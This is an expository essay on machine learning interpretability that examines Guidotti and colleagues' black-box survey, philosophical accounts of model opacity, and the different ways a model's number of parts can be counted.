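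### A black box and its stand-in

The formal part of the survey uses two models. The black box, *b*, takes a record *x* with *m* input features and returns a decision, *b*(*x*) = *y*. The comprehensible predictor, *c*, does the same in a way that people can understand. For instance, *b* could be the bank's neural network and *c* a short decision tree. On a set of test records, a model's accuracy is the share of its outputs that match the true labels, and the fidelity of *c* is the share of records for which *c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*).

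Suppose that the bank tests both models on ten past borrowers, each of whom either defaulted or repaid. The network is right about eight of them, and the tree gives the same output as the network for nine. The network's accuracy is therefore 80% and the tree's fidelity is 90%. The tree's accuracy depends on which borrower the two models disagree about:

| The one borrower on whom they disagree | Network (*b*) | Tree (*c*) | Borrowers the tree gets right |
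|---|---|---|---|
| One of the eight the network got right | Right | Wrong | 7 of 10 |
| One of the two the network got wrong | Wrong | Right | 9 of 10 |

The lowest possible accuracy is 70% and the highest is 90%. It can't be 80%, because with only two classes, a model that differs from a wrong answer must give the right one. With a third class, such as "repaid late", both models could be wrong about the same borrower in different ways, and the tree could then classify eight borrowers correctly. In general, if *b* has accuracy *a* and *c* has fidelity *f*, the accuracy of *c* with two classes lies between |*a* + *f* − 1| and 1 − |*a* − *f*|.

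A tree that gets nine borrowers right predicts better than the network, but it explains the network less well than a tree with 100% fidelity would. The second tree would reproduce both of the network's errors, which is what the bank needs if it wants to find out why the network makes them.

The preprint and journal versions of Guidotti and colleagues' survey define *c* differently. In the preprint, *c* is a predictor for which a global or local explanation is available. Read literally, this would include a huge neural network once somebody had run LIME on one of its decisions. The journal version requires that people can give a symbolic interpretation of how *c* itself arrives at its decisions. LIME doesn't supply one, since it only queries the network from outside. However, the journal version keeps the old phrase as a gloss, so it doesn't completely rule out such a network.

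### Four ways of opening the box

Guidotti and colleagues say that a method opens a black box if it solves any of four problems.

Model explanation means finding a *c* that imitates the whole of *b*. Trepan, a method from 1996, does this by running inputs through a neural network and building a decision tree from the outputs. An ordinary tree-building program runs short of data near the bottom of the tree. For example, if 10,000 borrowers pass through ten levels of tests, fewer than ten on average reach each of the 1,024 end points. Trepan avoids this shortage by using the network to label as many more cases as it needs.

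Outcome explanation only has to account for one decision, so *c* can be local. LIME is a method of this kind. It fits its simple model to random cases generated near the applicant and gives more weight to the closer ones. For images, many methods produce a saliency mask, which highlights the areas that contributed most to the output. The survey cites a classifier that labelled animals as wolves and not huskies solely because there was snow in the background. A mask that highlighted the snow would have revealed this.

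Model inspection does not need a *c*. For example, an analyst might raise the income on an application in steps from $20,000 to $60,000 and plot how the predicted risk changes. In the journal version, model inspection also includes finding the units of a network that are responsible for particular decisions. Both versions mention a 2017 discovery that a single unit in a trained network could judge the sentiment of a text about as well as strong existing methods. So in 2018 Guidotti and colleagues already knew of at least one part of a neural network that people could interpret.

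In the last problem, transparent box design, the bank trains an understandable model on its records instead of training a network, so there is no *b*. One method in the survey produces lists of IF-THEN statements for medical scoring, which its developers intended to be both accurate and interpretable.

Solving either of the first two problems lets people understand the model *c*, but *b* remains as opaque as before.

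### Opaqueness describes *b*, and size mostly describes *c*

Guidotti and colleagues introduce opaqueness in their survey when they describe *b*. In the preprint, they call *b* a black box because people cannot understand the reasoning behind it and because its output gives no clue to why *b* produced it. They then call it an opaque classifier. The journal version instead uses the two-part definition, in which the internals of *b* are either unknown or known but uninterpretable.

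Only the first half of this later description, which covers secrecy, gives a reason why people can't understand a model. Saying that a published network is uninterpretable because people can't interpret its internals just repeats the claim. Anyone who claims that opaqueness *makes* a network uninterpretable needs a more specific account of what is unreadable about the network's weights, which the survey does not contain.

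In their conclusion, Guidotti and colleagues mention another way a model can be hidden. Nearly all the methods they review assume that people know which input features the black box uses. But a lender could link an application form to data from other sources, and then even a correct explanation in terms of the form would leave out part of what the model used.

Guidotti and colleagues discuss size in a separate section on complexity. They say that researchers often treat complexity as the opposite of interpretability, and usually estimate it roughly from the size of the model. They list several measures of size, such as the depth of a tree. One comes from a 2016 paper by Hara and colleagues, who measured complexity by the number of regions, which the survey describes as "the parts of the model".

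A region is a group of cases that the model treats alike. The two-test mortgage tree has three: borrowers with scores above 748, borrowers with lower scores who are behind on payments, and borrowers with lower scores who are not. Hara and colleagues worked on models that add up the outputs of many trees, where the number of regions can grow very quickly. If ten trees each split the borrowers once, on ten different features, their sum can have 1,024 regions. Hara and colleagues therefore fit a simpler model that approximates the original with a small fixed number of regions, such as ten.

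Most of the measures in the section on complexity apply to trees, rules and linear models, the kinds of model the survey uses for *c*. Guidotti and colleagues add in the journal version that all these models are interpretable only at "human-reasonable sizes". A linear model with too many features may be overwhelming, and people may be unable to manage a tree that is too deep and wide, even if it captures the logic of the black box perfectly. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* similarly concludes that choosing a certain kind of model doesn't guarantee interpretability and that designers have to work for it.

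The survey supports the idea that too many parts can make a model uninterpretable, but mainly for models that would otherwise be easy to understand. It gives no number of weights above which a neural network becomes a black box.

### Which models are on which list

Guidotti and colleagues report that researchers recognise a small set of interpretable models: decision trees, rules and linear models. They list neural networks, deep neural networks, tree ensembles and support vector machines as black boxes. A tree ensemble combines the predictions of many decision trees. A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary that depends on a subset of the training cases. The journal version adds "non-linear models" to the black boxes.

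The first list records what three earlier works considered easy to understand. The second contains the models that the reviewed papers had tried to explain, so a model could be included just because somebody had published a method for explaining it. Neither list is the result of a test. In the preprint's conclusion, Guidotti and colleagues say that nobody had seriously addressed how to measure how comprehensible an explanation is to people, and that such a measure would have to account for people's expertise and available time.

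The lists also overlap, so whether people can understand a particular model depends on more than its type. The survey describes a method that converts *linear* support vector machines into interpretable rules, and treats the original machine as the black box. But a linear support vector machine classifies a case by checking whether a weighted sum of its features falls above or below a threshold, which is the same calculation as in a linear model that refuses applicants above a certain risk. The journal version also gives rational functions (one polynomial divided by another) as examples of interpretable predictors, but even one as short as *x*/(*k* + *x*), where training sets the parameter *k*, fits the survey's description of a non-linear model too.

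Tree ensembles are the most interesting case for the number of parts. Each tree may be quite readable, and nothing about it need be secret, but according to the survey, the whole forest is generally hard to understand. The difficulty seems to come mostly from the number of trees. Still, counting them can exaggerate the problem. The survey cites work from 1998 which found that an ensemble may contain hundreds of distinct trees, but many of them differ by only a few tests. The researchers grouped similar trees and used one typical tree from each group as the explanation.

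### Who paired the two properties

The preprint does not pair opaqueness and the number of parts as causes anywhere from its introduction to its conclusion. The journal version does not pair them in the definitions, the section on complexity or the statement of the four problems, where a reader would expect it. Guidotti and colleagues use the word "component" for size once, when they report that an earlier work treats model size as a component in measuring interpretability. A later writer summarising the survey could have started from that sentence and added the opaqueness of *b*, but this is a guess.

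Karim and colleagues, also writing in 2018, come closer to pairing opaqueness with number of parts. They give four causes that make machine learning techniques black boxes. One is that developers usually train a model to do well on a single measure, such as accuracy, which does not completely describe the real problem. Another is "model opaqueness", and their example is a deep network's weight matrix, which they describe as very big as well as incomprehensible. So size and unreadability appear together, but within one cause. It remains unclear who first presented them as two separate causes.

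Guidotti and colleagues say that black boxes are opaque and that even a tree or a set of rules becomes unmanageable when it is too large. They also report that other researchers estimate complexity by size. The claim that two components make a model uninterpretable, one of them being the number of weights in a neural network, is a later reading. It is plausible given what they say about forests of trees, but a writer who relies on it would need to argue for it, not just cite the survey.

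### What changed in the later survey

Members of the same group extended the work in *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021). They sort methods by the type of explanation they return and the type of data they handle, rather than mainly by the four problems. They keep the earlier definition of interpretability and give deep learning models and ensembles as examples of black boxes.

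Guidotti and colleagues write that high performance generally comes from complex models that "hide" the logic of their internal processes, and that people therefore call these models black boxes. On this view, complexity causes opaqueness, so the two are hardly separate components. The view also fits the three-weight credit model badly, since that model is simple and still hard to read.

Bodria and colleagues define complexity as the effort a user needs to comprehend an explanation, which can depend on her background and the time she has. The same decision tree can then be more complex for a loan applicant than for a statistician. This definition replaces the one based on the number of parts, though that number may still be a useful clue to the effort.

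Their 2021 treatment of fidelity is in one respect less demanding than the one in the 2018 journal version. In 2018, the stand-in and the network have to agree on test records. In 2021, the comparison can use the cases on which the stand-in was trained, and a large tree may match the network closely on those cases without matching it on new ones.

They also describe tests that come closer to Miller's definition. In a deletion test, a researcher removes the features that an explanation presents as important and checks how the black box responds. If those features caused the decision, removing them should change it. This improves on fidelity, which measures only agreement between outputs and can't show whether the decision would change. The deletion test can still mislead a researcher who removes features one at a time if the decision had more than one sufficient cause.

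## Opaqueness: the ways a model can be unreadable

Guidotti and colleagues' survey does not give a specific account of what makes a model unreadable. Philosophers and social scientists have tried to give one, mostly using the term "opacity". Their accounts describe different conditions, and a remedy for one often does not fix another.

### Hidden models and unintelligible ones

Rudin, who argues against using black boxes where the stakes are high, distinguishes proprietary black boxes from those too complicated to comprehend. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (Doran, Schulz and Besold, 2017) divides opaque systems in nearly the same way. Some are opaque because a company licenses its software without revealing how it works. Others are opaque even to someone who inspects the algorithm, because inspecting it gives no insight into how the system gets from inputs to outputs. If a company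 disclosed a secret neural network, the network would therefore still be a black box, because it would still be too complicated to comprehend.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on machine learning algorithms adds that opacity depends on the reader's abilities. In *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, Facchini and Termine list her three forms of opacity as deliberate secrecy by a company or state, technical illiteracy, and the way algorithms operate at the scale of application. An applicant refused credit may be unable to read the code of a linear credit model that a programmer could easily follow. Disclosing the code won't help her unless she learns to read it or someone explains it. Burrell attributes the opacity of machine learning to a mismatch between optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason and find meaning. Her third form thus combines two difficulties,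 the number of quantities and their lack of meaning.

Open-weight networks are a useful test case because anyone can download every weight. Suppose a network has 7 billion weights, and its developer has published the code that runs it but not the training data. Reading the weights at one per second would take about 222 years. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, makes much the same point as Rudner and Toner, that deep networks are fully transparent mathematically but "largely semantically unintelligible". The abstract of AI3SD's talk *Interpreting opacity* calls it puzzling that leading designers describe these networks as inexplicable even though we know everything that goes on inside them.

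### Knowing all the relevant elements

The philosopher Paul Humphreys developed his account of opacity for computer simulations in science. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* quotes his 2009 definition, under which a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at that time. These are roughly the elements she must know about to justify a claim that relies on the process. The two-test mortgage tree is opaque in this sense to a loan officer until she has read it, which takes a few seconds.

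Duede uses a stronger version, in which it is *impossible* for a scientist to know all the relevant factors. Nobody can know 7 billion weights, so the open network is opaque if every weight is relevant, which depends on the claim being made. A bank that claims only that the network was right about 94% of past borrowers needs test results, not weights. If it claims that the network refused an applicant because of her late payments, it needs to know how the output depended on those payments.

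In 2004 Humphreys attributed opacity partly to speed, since some models run too fast for people to follow in detail. Creel replies that even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but people can examine it afterwards. The open network supports her point. An engineer can stop it after each layer and print every intermediate number, but still won't know why it gave its output.

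Humphreys also suggested that a process is transparent if one can split it into steps that are methodologically acceptable, both individually and in combination. It is easy to split a network into individually acceptable steps, each a multiplication, an addition or a simple function such as ReLU, but nobody can say what most of them are for. Lipton's decomposability is more demanding on this point because it requires each part to have an intuitive meaning.

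### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel sets aside opacity caused by secrecy or lack of skill and focuses on the opacity that troubles skilled builders and users of computer systems. She distinguishes three forms of transparency. The first, functional transparency, is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs. The second, structural transparency, is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many languages and arrangements, so someone may know the algorithm without understanding a particular program that uses it.

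Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the input data. For example, computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit of the total. One machine could therefore refuse an applicant exactly at a bank's threshold while another approves the same applicant, and nobody could discover why by studying the algorithm alone.

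A program can lack functional transparency even for the people who wrote it. Climate modellers join separate models of the oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and often add "kludges", local fixes that make the whole program work but have no theoretical justification. A programmer can read the code of a kludge without being able to tell which part of the climate it describes.

A lack of transparency can have serious consequences when nobody can check the output another way. Creel reports that physicists at the Large Hadron Collider considered using deep learning to sort particle collisions. The sorting procedure discards all but 100 of the 600 million collisions detected each second. Some physicists called the change "a nightmare" because they wanted to understand the algorithm used to select which collisions to discard.

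According to Duede, neural networks lack both functional and structural transparency. He reasons that a network develops its algorithm by itself during training, so people cannot know which algorithm it is or how the weights carry it out. This doesn't follow, because training can also produce the mortgage tree, whose rule anyone can read. Creel writes more carefully that a program generated by machine learning *may* lack functional transparency, and adds that generated algorithms are often complex, long and unintuitive. If nobody designed a rule, that explains why nobody knew it in advance, but people's inability to read it afterwards must have another explanation, such as its length.

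### Access, meaning and the world outside the model

Facchini and Termine argue that a model's opacity depends on what people want to know, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. Neuroscientists who study vision may find a deep network more transparent than a set of rules, because the network shows how something that works roughly like a brain could perform the task. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations cause a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a network, because neither describes the mechanism.

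They call the biologist's problem link opacity, meaning that the model provides too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon it predicts. An economist could make the same complaint about the mortgage tree, which shows that late payments are associated with default but not why people default. Miller's definition concerns the cause of the model's decision, so it doesn't cover this complaint, and the tree is interpretable in Miller's sense even though it is link-opaque to the economist.

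An opaque network can still help researchers understand a phenomenon. Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a connection between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a network to predict an algebraic property, the signature, from geometric ones, and it was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They then measured how strongly each geometric property affected the network's error and used the three that mattered most to form a conjecture. The network remained opaque, but a proof of the conjecture would not depend on the network.

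Access opacity is a difficulty with the system itself. On Facchini and Termine's account, a person has access to an element only if she can locate it *and* work out what it does in the whole system, so downloading a weight is not enough. They give three causes, which match Burrell's: the designers' disclosure policy, the person's knowledge and the system's complexity. Complexity depends on the number of elements and relations between them (size) and on the type of elements (format). The training data, the training procedure and the trained model can each be opaque separately, and the developer of the open network has left one of them hidden.

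Semantic opacity occurs when people cannot give a meaning to the information in a system because of the format in which it is stored or processed. A rule refers to things such as late payments. According to Facchini and Termine, a network's parameters have only an instrumental meaning, as the values that minimise prediction error. But training also sets the weights of a linear model to reduce error, and people can read the weight on late payments only because they know what a late payment is. The weights deep inside a network have no known connection to something people have a concept of, though such connections may exist. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to give these internal parts a meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as an attempt to uncover the causal mechanisms of neural networks.

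### Which properties cause opaqueness

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines five common properties of deep networks, each of which other writers have blamed for opacity:

- size: the network has overwhelmingly many parameters
- continuity: it calculates with continuous values and not with discrete symbols
- nonlinearity: its decision boundaries are not straight
- instrumentality: it relies on parameters that have no defined meaning
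- incrementality: training adjusts the parameters a little at a time, on small random batches of data in a particular order

He also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its parameters. A doctor can similarly justify a cancer diagnosis either by pointing to a patch on an X-ray or by comparing the patient's symptoms with those of earlier patients.

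Søgaard tests whether a property causes opaqueness by adding it to a small model that people can understand and considering whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test, because the network would remain opaque if it had a second source of opaqueness. His starting models are decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier combines separate evidence from each input feature, using frequencies that a person could count by hand.

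Continuity and nonlinearity fail the test, since naive Bayes classifiers are continuous and decision trees are nonlinear. Søgaard adds an example with a chain of two ReLU-like steps. The first step turns *x* into 3*x* + 4 if *x* is above 30, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If the result is above 15, the second step multiplies it by 4 and adds 3; otherwise the output is *x*. A reader can work out that inputs up to 15 stay the same, those above 15 and up to 30 become 4*x* + 3, and those above 30 become 12*x* + 19. An input of 20 gives 83, and an input of 40 gives 499.

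This counts against the view of the philosopher John Zerilli, who holds that a linear model too large to take in at once can still be understood piece by piece, but that a nonlinear model cannot. Søgaard replies with the example of a rule that returns "confident" if a small model's probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, which is nonlinear but easy to understand.

His example of instrumentality is a decision tree that tests an object's mass, a compound of volume and density. The tree is still readable, so he concludes that compound quantities do not by themselves make a model opaque.

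Size can make a model inference-opaque. If a 50-word film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a reader can see that the four outweigh the two. As reviews get longer, the number of words that matter eventually exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory, and even a naive Bayes classifier becomes inference-opaque.

Incrementality cannot cause inference-opacity. Developers usually start training from random weights, and there is a tiny chance that these would exactly match the weights another network reached by training. The two networks would be equally hard to read, although one had not been trained. But incrementality does cause training-opacity, even in a network with two parameters, because the parameters' values can depend on the order of the batches, which developers usually don't record. Søgaard makes an exception for training methods that produce the same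 model whatever the order. He concludes that, of the five properties, only size is sufficient for inference-opacity and only incrementality is sufficient for training-opacity.

His argument about size works for understanding a model as a whole, which his definition requires, but less well for understanding single decisions. A deep tree uses only a few of its tests for any one applicant. Similarly, a naive Bayes classifier with a million word weights may need just six of them for a six-word review. A person can understand the cause of that decision even though the whole classifier is too large to understand. Size is a serious obstacle to interpretability in Miller's sense mainly when a great many parts contribute to the same decision, as they do in a typical neural network.

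The test also detects only properties that are sufficient on their own. In a footnote, Søgaard accepts that some parameters play more complex roles than others, and that a product of shifted sine waves is arguably harder to grasp than a sum of whole numbers. A property that reduced the number of parts people could cope with from a thousand to ten would fail his test, but it would largely explain why a model with a hundred parts was unreadable. He considers the objection that the five properties work together, and replies that many deep networks lack nonlinear functions and that others use two-valued parameters. This shows that a network can be opaque without these properties, but they may still contribute to opaqueness when they are present.

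Training-opacity can also come from a random start. K-means, a method that sorts cases into *k* groups around central points, gives results that depend on where those points start, and Søgaard attributes its training-opacity to this randomness. Keeping a record of the batches would not completely solve the problem for a large network either, again because of size. If a million weights each change 100,000 times, the record contains 100 billion changes.

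Søgaard also asks what we are comparing a network to when we call it opaque. In his example, a doctor called Mary has, by chance, seen sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows. When she diagnoses it in Eric, who also has them, neither of them can be certain that his eyebrows did not influence her. With a network, one could in theory print out every calculation. An auditor could also rerun the network with different eyebrows, which nobody can do with Mary. These advantages make the network easier to investigate without making it easier to read.

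### One open network, several verdicts

The table applies each account to the network with 7 billion public weights and unpublished training data.

| Account | Is the network opaque? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin: proprietary | No | Anyone can download the weights and code |
| Rudin: too complicated | Yes | Nobody can comprehend the whole function |
| Burrell: secrecy | Partly | The training data are secret |
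| Burrell: technical illiteracy | To most people | Reading the code takes training |
| Burrell: scale of application | Yes | The calculation does not suit human reasoning, even for experts |
| Humphreys | Yes, if every weight is relevant | Nobody can know all the weights |
| Creel: algorithm | Yes | Nobody can state the learned rule in full |
| Creel: structure | Yes | Nobody can say in full how the weights carry out the rule |
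| Creel: run | Not to someone who runs it herself | She can record the inputs, hardware and every intermediate number |
| Facchini and Termine: access | Yes | People can locate a weight but not work out its role |
| Facchini and Termine: link | Depends on the purpose | It may reveal little about the causes of what it predicts |
| Facchini and Termine: semantic | Yes | The weights have no standard meaning |
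| Søgaard: inference | Yes | It has too many parameters |
| Søgaard: training | Yes | The data and the order of the batches are unavailable |

If the developer published the training data, the network would no longer be secret in Burrell's sense, but most of the other entries would stay the same.

### Is opaqueness independent of the number of parts?

Several accounts treat size as one source of opacity. It is part of Burrell's third form, access opacity and inference-opacity. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, likewise write that a model looks opaque if so many elements matter that a person can't follow the calculation in a reasonable time. If "opaqueness" is used this broadly, listing the number of parts as a second component counts size twice. Usage is still unsettled, and Raleigh and Knoks (2025) returned to the subject in *Clarifying the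 Opacity of Neural Networks*, published in *Minds and Machines*.

Søgaard goes further and explains even meaningless parts by size. If a compound variable is hard to understand, he argues, that is because it combines too many things. A small example supports him. Suppose that a bank's model calculates risk as 2*u* − *v*, where *u* and *v* are unnamed internal quantities:

u = 0.3 × late payments + 0.1 × debt

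v = 0.2 × income − 0.1 × late payments

A reader can substitute these into the formula and get

risk = 0.7 × late payments + 0.2 × debt − 0.2 × income

The substitution has removed the unnamed quantities, and each remaining number has a clear role. With thousands of unnamed quantities, each followed by a ReLU, the substitution would produce far too many separate cases to read.

However, mass is a convenient choice for testing instrumentality, because people already have a concept of it. A harder test would use a compound that nobody has a concept of, such as a borrower's age multiplied by the square root of her debt. A loan officer could calculate it but might have no idea why it should matter. Søgaard also points out that people traditionally class k-means as transparent, even though the groups it produces have no direct counterparts in the world. That tradition is weak evidence, because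 the usual lists of transparent models are part of the dispute.

Facchini and Termine, by contrast, hold that neither access opacity nor semantic opacity is logically necessary or sufficient for the other, although poor access can cause semantic opacity. For example, a kludge in a climate model may be a single public line of code that nobody can connect with anything in the climate. Wetzel and colleagues similarly suggest that complexity "may be a detached issue" from opacity. They note that large networks can learn simple representations, and that what a unit tracks may seem arbitrary to people even when they know what it is.

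Søgaard proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque. A well-known formula provides a possible counterexample. A model could scale an applicant's income to a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace *x* with 4*x*(1 − *x*) fifty times in a row, and approve her if the result is above 0.5. On average, each repetition roughly doubles a small difference, so two applicants whose incomes differ by one part in ten million can get opposite decisions. An expert could explain one approval by going through the calculation, but couldn't say in general which incomes lead to approval. Wetzel and colleagues count this kind of sensitivity as a source of opacity because it obscures which details matter.

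Søgaard defines size as the number of parameters, and this rule has only a handful. It is therefore a counterexample to his hypothesis unless size also includes the length of the calculation, which here is fifty repetitions. Still, no bank would use such a rule, so we can learn little from it about small models in practice.

There is also a practical reason to keep the two properties apart, which is that they need different remedies. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarising a book, where a shorter summary has to leave more out. He would look for a smaller model whose parameters θ minimise

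Σ ℓ(yᵢᵃ, yᵢᵒ) + λ‖θ‖₀

Here yᵢᵃ and yᵢᵒ are the outputs of the smaller model and the original network for case *i*, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The term ‖θ‖₀ counts the smaller model's non-zero parameters, and λ sets the penalty for each one. He notes that some methods can remove nineteen out of twenty parameters with only a small drop in performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000 left.

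The formula doesn't account for whether a parameter has a meaning. If both models matched the network equally well, the three-weight credit model, with its unnamed mixtures, would rank above the more readable forty-weight one. Conversely, if every unit of a large network were correctly labelled, the loan officer could look up what any unit meant, but there would still be far too many to consider together.

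## Number of parts: how a model's size is counted

Researchers measure a model's size by counting its elements, but they count different elements in different types of model. Even a single decision tree can be measured by its number of tests, its number of end points or its depth. Guidotti and colleagues say that evaluating a model's complexity is very hard, and report that the literature devotes little space to it.

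### What researchers count

Researchers usually measure a linear model's size by counting its non-zero weights. A feature with a weight of zero can't affect the output, so a credit model with 500 features but only twelve non-zero weights effectively uses twelve features. For trees, researchers often use depth, the largest number of tests on any path from the top to an end point.

Researchers measure a rule's length by the number of attribute-value pairs in its condition, where each pair is one requirement, such as "credit score above 748". The rule "IF the score is 748 or below AND the borrower is behind with payments, THEN default" has a length of two. For a whole rule list, they typically add up the pairs in all the rules. But some cases match an early rule and need far less checking than others, so Guidotti and colleagues suggest that the average number of conditions checked per case could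 be "a more honest measure".

Suppose a list has forty rules with two conditions each, or 80 conditions in total. The first rule covers 90% of applicants, and the rest are spread evenly over the other thirty-nine. An applicant covered by the first rule needs two checks and the others need 42 on average, so the overall average is 6. If no two rules overlap, the bank could move the first rule to the end without changing any output. The average would then rise to 76, while the total number of conditions would still be 80. The average is a better guide than the total to how much work it takes to use the list, but it depends on who applies. It also doesn't show that, in the original order, an applicant covered by the fortieth rule needs 80 checks.

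Hara and Hayashi (2016), in *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable*, count regions, which lets them compare a single tree with an ensemble. Two cases are in the same region if each tree sends both to the same end point. If one tree splits applicants at an income of 30 and another splits them at 40, there are three regions: below 30, between 30 and 40, and above 40. If the second tree splits them on debt instead, there are four regions. In a longer paper with the same main title, Hara and Hayashi show an ensemble whose first five trees produce around 1,000 regions.

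They call an ensemble interpretable if it has few enough regions, "say, less than ten". They assumed this and did not test it on readers. In both experiments in the shorter paper, the simpler model they fit to the ensemble had four regions. One experiment used artificial data with two features between 0 and 1, where the output was about 1 if exactly one feature was below 0.5, and about 0 otherwise. The true pattern therefore had four regions, but the ensemble split it into 744. The simpler model recovered the four regions with a test error of 0.02, compared with 0.01 for the ensemble.

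In the other experiment, the models predicted how much heating 768 buildings needed. The ensemble had more than 100 regions and an error of 0.22, while the four-region model had an error of 20.19, about ninety times as large. Those four rules therefore describe a model that behaves quite differently from the ensemble. An ordinary decision tree with 37 regions did even worse, with an error of 168.19, but that figure is doubtful. The tree's published rules split a building's relative compactness at 624.75, while the four-region model splits it at 0.75, so Hara and Hayashi may have mixed up some columns.

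The four rules can overlap, and even the count of four leaves out the formula that determines which one applies. For each region, this formula has one weight for every test in the original ensemble. Anyone calculating the simpler model's outputs by hand would need all of these weights as well as the four rules.

### The whole model and one decision

A full binary tree of depth *d* has 2ᵈ − 1 tests, because each level has twice as many as the one above, but a single decision uses only *d* of them. A tree of depth 3 has 7 tests and uses 3 per decision, while a tree of depth 10 has 1,023 and uses 10. A forest of 500 trees of depth 10 has 511,500 tests and uses 5,000 per decision, because every tree contributes to the result.

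A small neural network for recognising handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, followed by a layer of 128 units and a layer of 10, one for each digit. The first of these layers has 784 × 128 = 100,352 weights and the second has 128 × 10 = 1,280. Adding one bias per unit gives 101,770 parameters. The network multiplies by each weight once per image, so each decision takes 101,632 multiplications.

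The forest has about five times as many tests as the network has parameters, but a single decision takes about a twentieth as many steps. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, attribute the difference to how models process information. A tree works sequentially, with each test ruling out part of the tree, while a network processes its inputs concurrently. Some of the network's 128 units may output zero. If half do, 640 multiplications in the last layer contribute nothing, but a person would have to do all 100,352 multiplications in the first layer to find out which units those were.

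Some recent language models use only some of their parameters at a time. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters for the open-weight model of that name, of which 52 billion are "active", meaning they are used for any one token (a word or piece of a word). The model has a mixture-of-experts design, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. For each token, a small part of the network selects a few experts and skips the rest. The active parameters include those in the selected experts and those outside the experts that every token needs. Mistral Small 4, a smaller model from the same company, has 128 experts, and Mistral AI reports that 4 are active per token.

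About 5% of Mistral Large 4's parameters, or 52 billion, are active at a time, but different tokens can use different experts, so a long answer may involve far more. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) gives AlexNet, an image classifier with 62 million parameters, as an example of a really complicated model. Mistral Large 4 has about 17,000 times as many parameters in total, and more than 800 times as many active at a time.

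| Model | Parts in the model | Parts used in one decision |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, ten features | 10 weights | 10 weights |
| Tree of depth 3 | 7 tests | 3 tests |
| Tree of depth 10 | 1,023 tests | 10 tests |
| Forest of 500 trees of depth 10 | 511,500 tests | 5,000 tests |
| Digit network | 101,770 parameters | 101,770 parameters |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.05 trillion parameters | 52 billion parameters per token |

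The middle column matters most for global interpretability, and the right-hand column for local interpretability. A refused applicant who asks what would have led to an approval also needs to know about branches of the tree that her case didn't reach. The nearest alternative might differ only in the last test on her path, but if she can't change the figure used in that test, she may have to search much more of the tree.

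One of the forest's decisions can also be described exactly without listing 5,000 tests. If several hundred of the tests on an applicant's paths require an income above various amounts, only the highest amount matters. With ten numerical features, the tests therefore reduce to at most twenty limits, a lower and an upper one for each feature. These limits mark out her region, and every applicant inside it gets the same output. But in a forest with a huge number of regions, the limits may be very close together. If she learns that the output is the same for any income between $25,310 and $25,340, she still has little idea whether income was the problem.

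### What a raw count leaves out

People can often treat many parts as one. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, examines how people grasp the function that a trained model computes. One of his examples is the generalised additive model, which replaces each weight in a linear model with a curve:

risk = f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(age)

If each curve takes twenty parameters to describe, the model has sixty. But a reader only has to look at three graphs, and can study them one at a time, because the effect of changing income doesn't depend on debt or age.

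Sokol and Vogt call this kind of interpretability modular. They argue that additive models and trees can, with some caveats, remain interpretable at any size, because a person can examine a few features or one branch and ignore the rest. They also cite the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can hold seven objects, plus or minus two, in working memory. Repeated exposure lets people combine pieces of information into larger chunks, so what counts as one object depends on experience. An experienced loan officer might think of income, rent and existing debt together as "affordability", while an applicant has to consider three separate figures.

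The estimate of seven therefore matters more when a person must compare many things at once, such as forty contributions to a credit score. It does not limit the number of parameters. It also does not limit the depth of a tree, since someone following a path considers one test at a time and can write down the results.

A count of parts also says little about how they interact. Räz discusses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), a type of model built from pieces that are zero on one side of a threshold and rise in a straight line on the other, much like ReLU. MARS can multiply these pieces together, as in this term:

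max(0, income − 30) × max(0, 10 − debt)

For applicants with incomes above 30, one more unit of income adds 6 to the term if debt is 4, 1 if debt is 9, and nothing if debt is 12. The term has just two thresholds, but the effect of income depends on debt. Ten features can form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, so a model with few features can still have many interactions.

The arrangement of the parts can matter too. In a trained MARS model, one can group the pieces by the features they involve, with those that involve only income in one group and those that involve only debt in another. This doesn't change the function or the number of pieces, but it might turn a list of thirty terms into a handful of graphs. It works best when no more than two features interact, because the joint effect of three is difficult to plot.

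People can also write the same function at very different sizes. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has both late payments and high debt, or both a new job and a low income. Two rules with four conditions in total can express this. The smallest equivalent tree that tests one of these facts at a time has six tests, because it must check for a new job and a low income on two branches. With ten such pairs of conditions, the rules would have 20 conditions and a tree built in the same way would have 2,046 tests. Guidotti and colleagues concede that it can be very subjective whether a model is more complex as a tree or as a set of rules.

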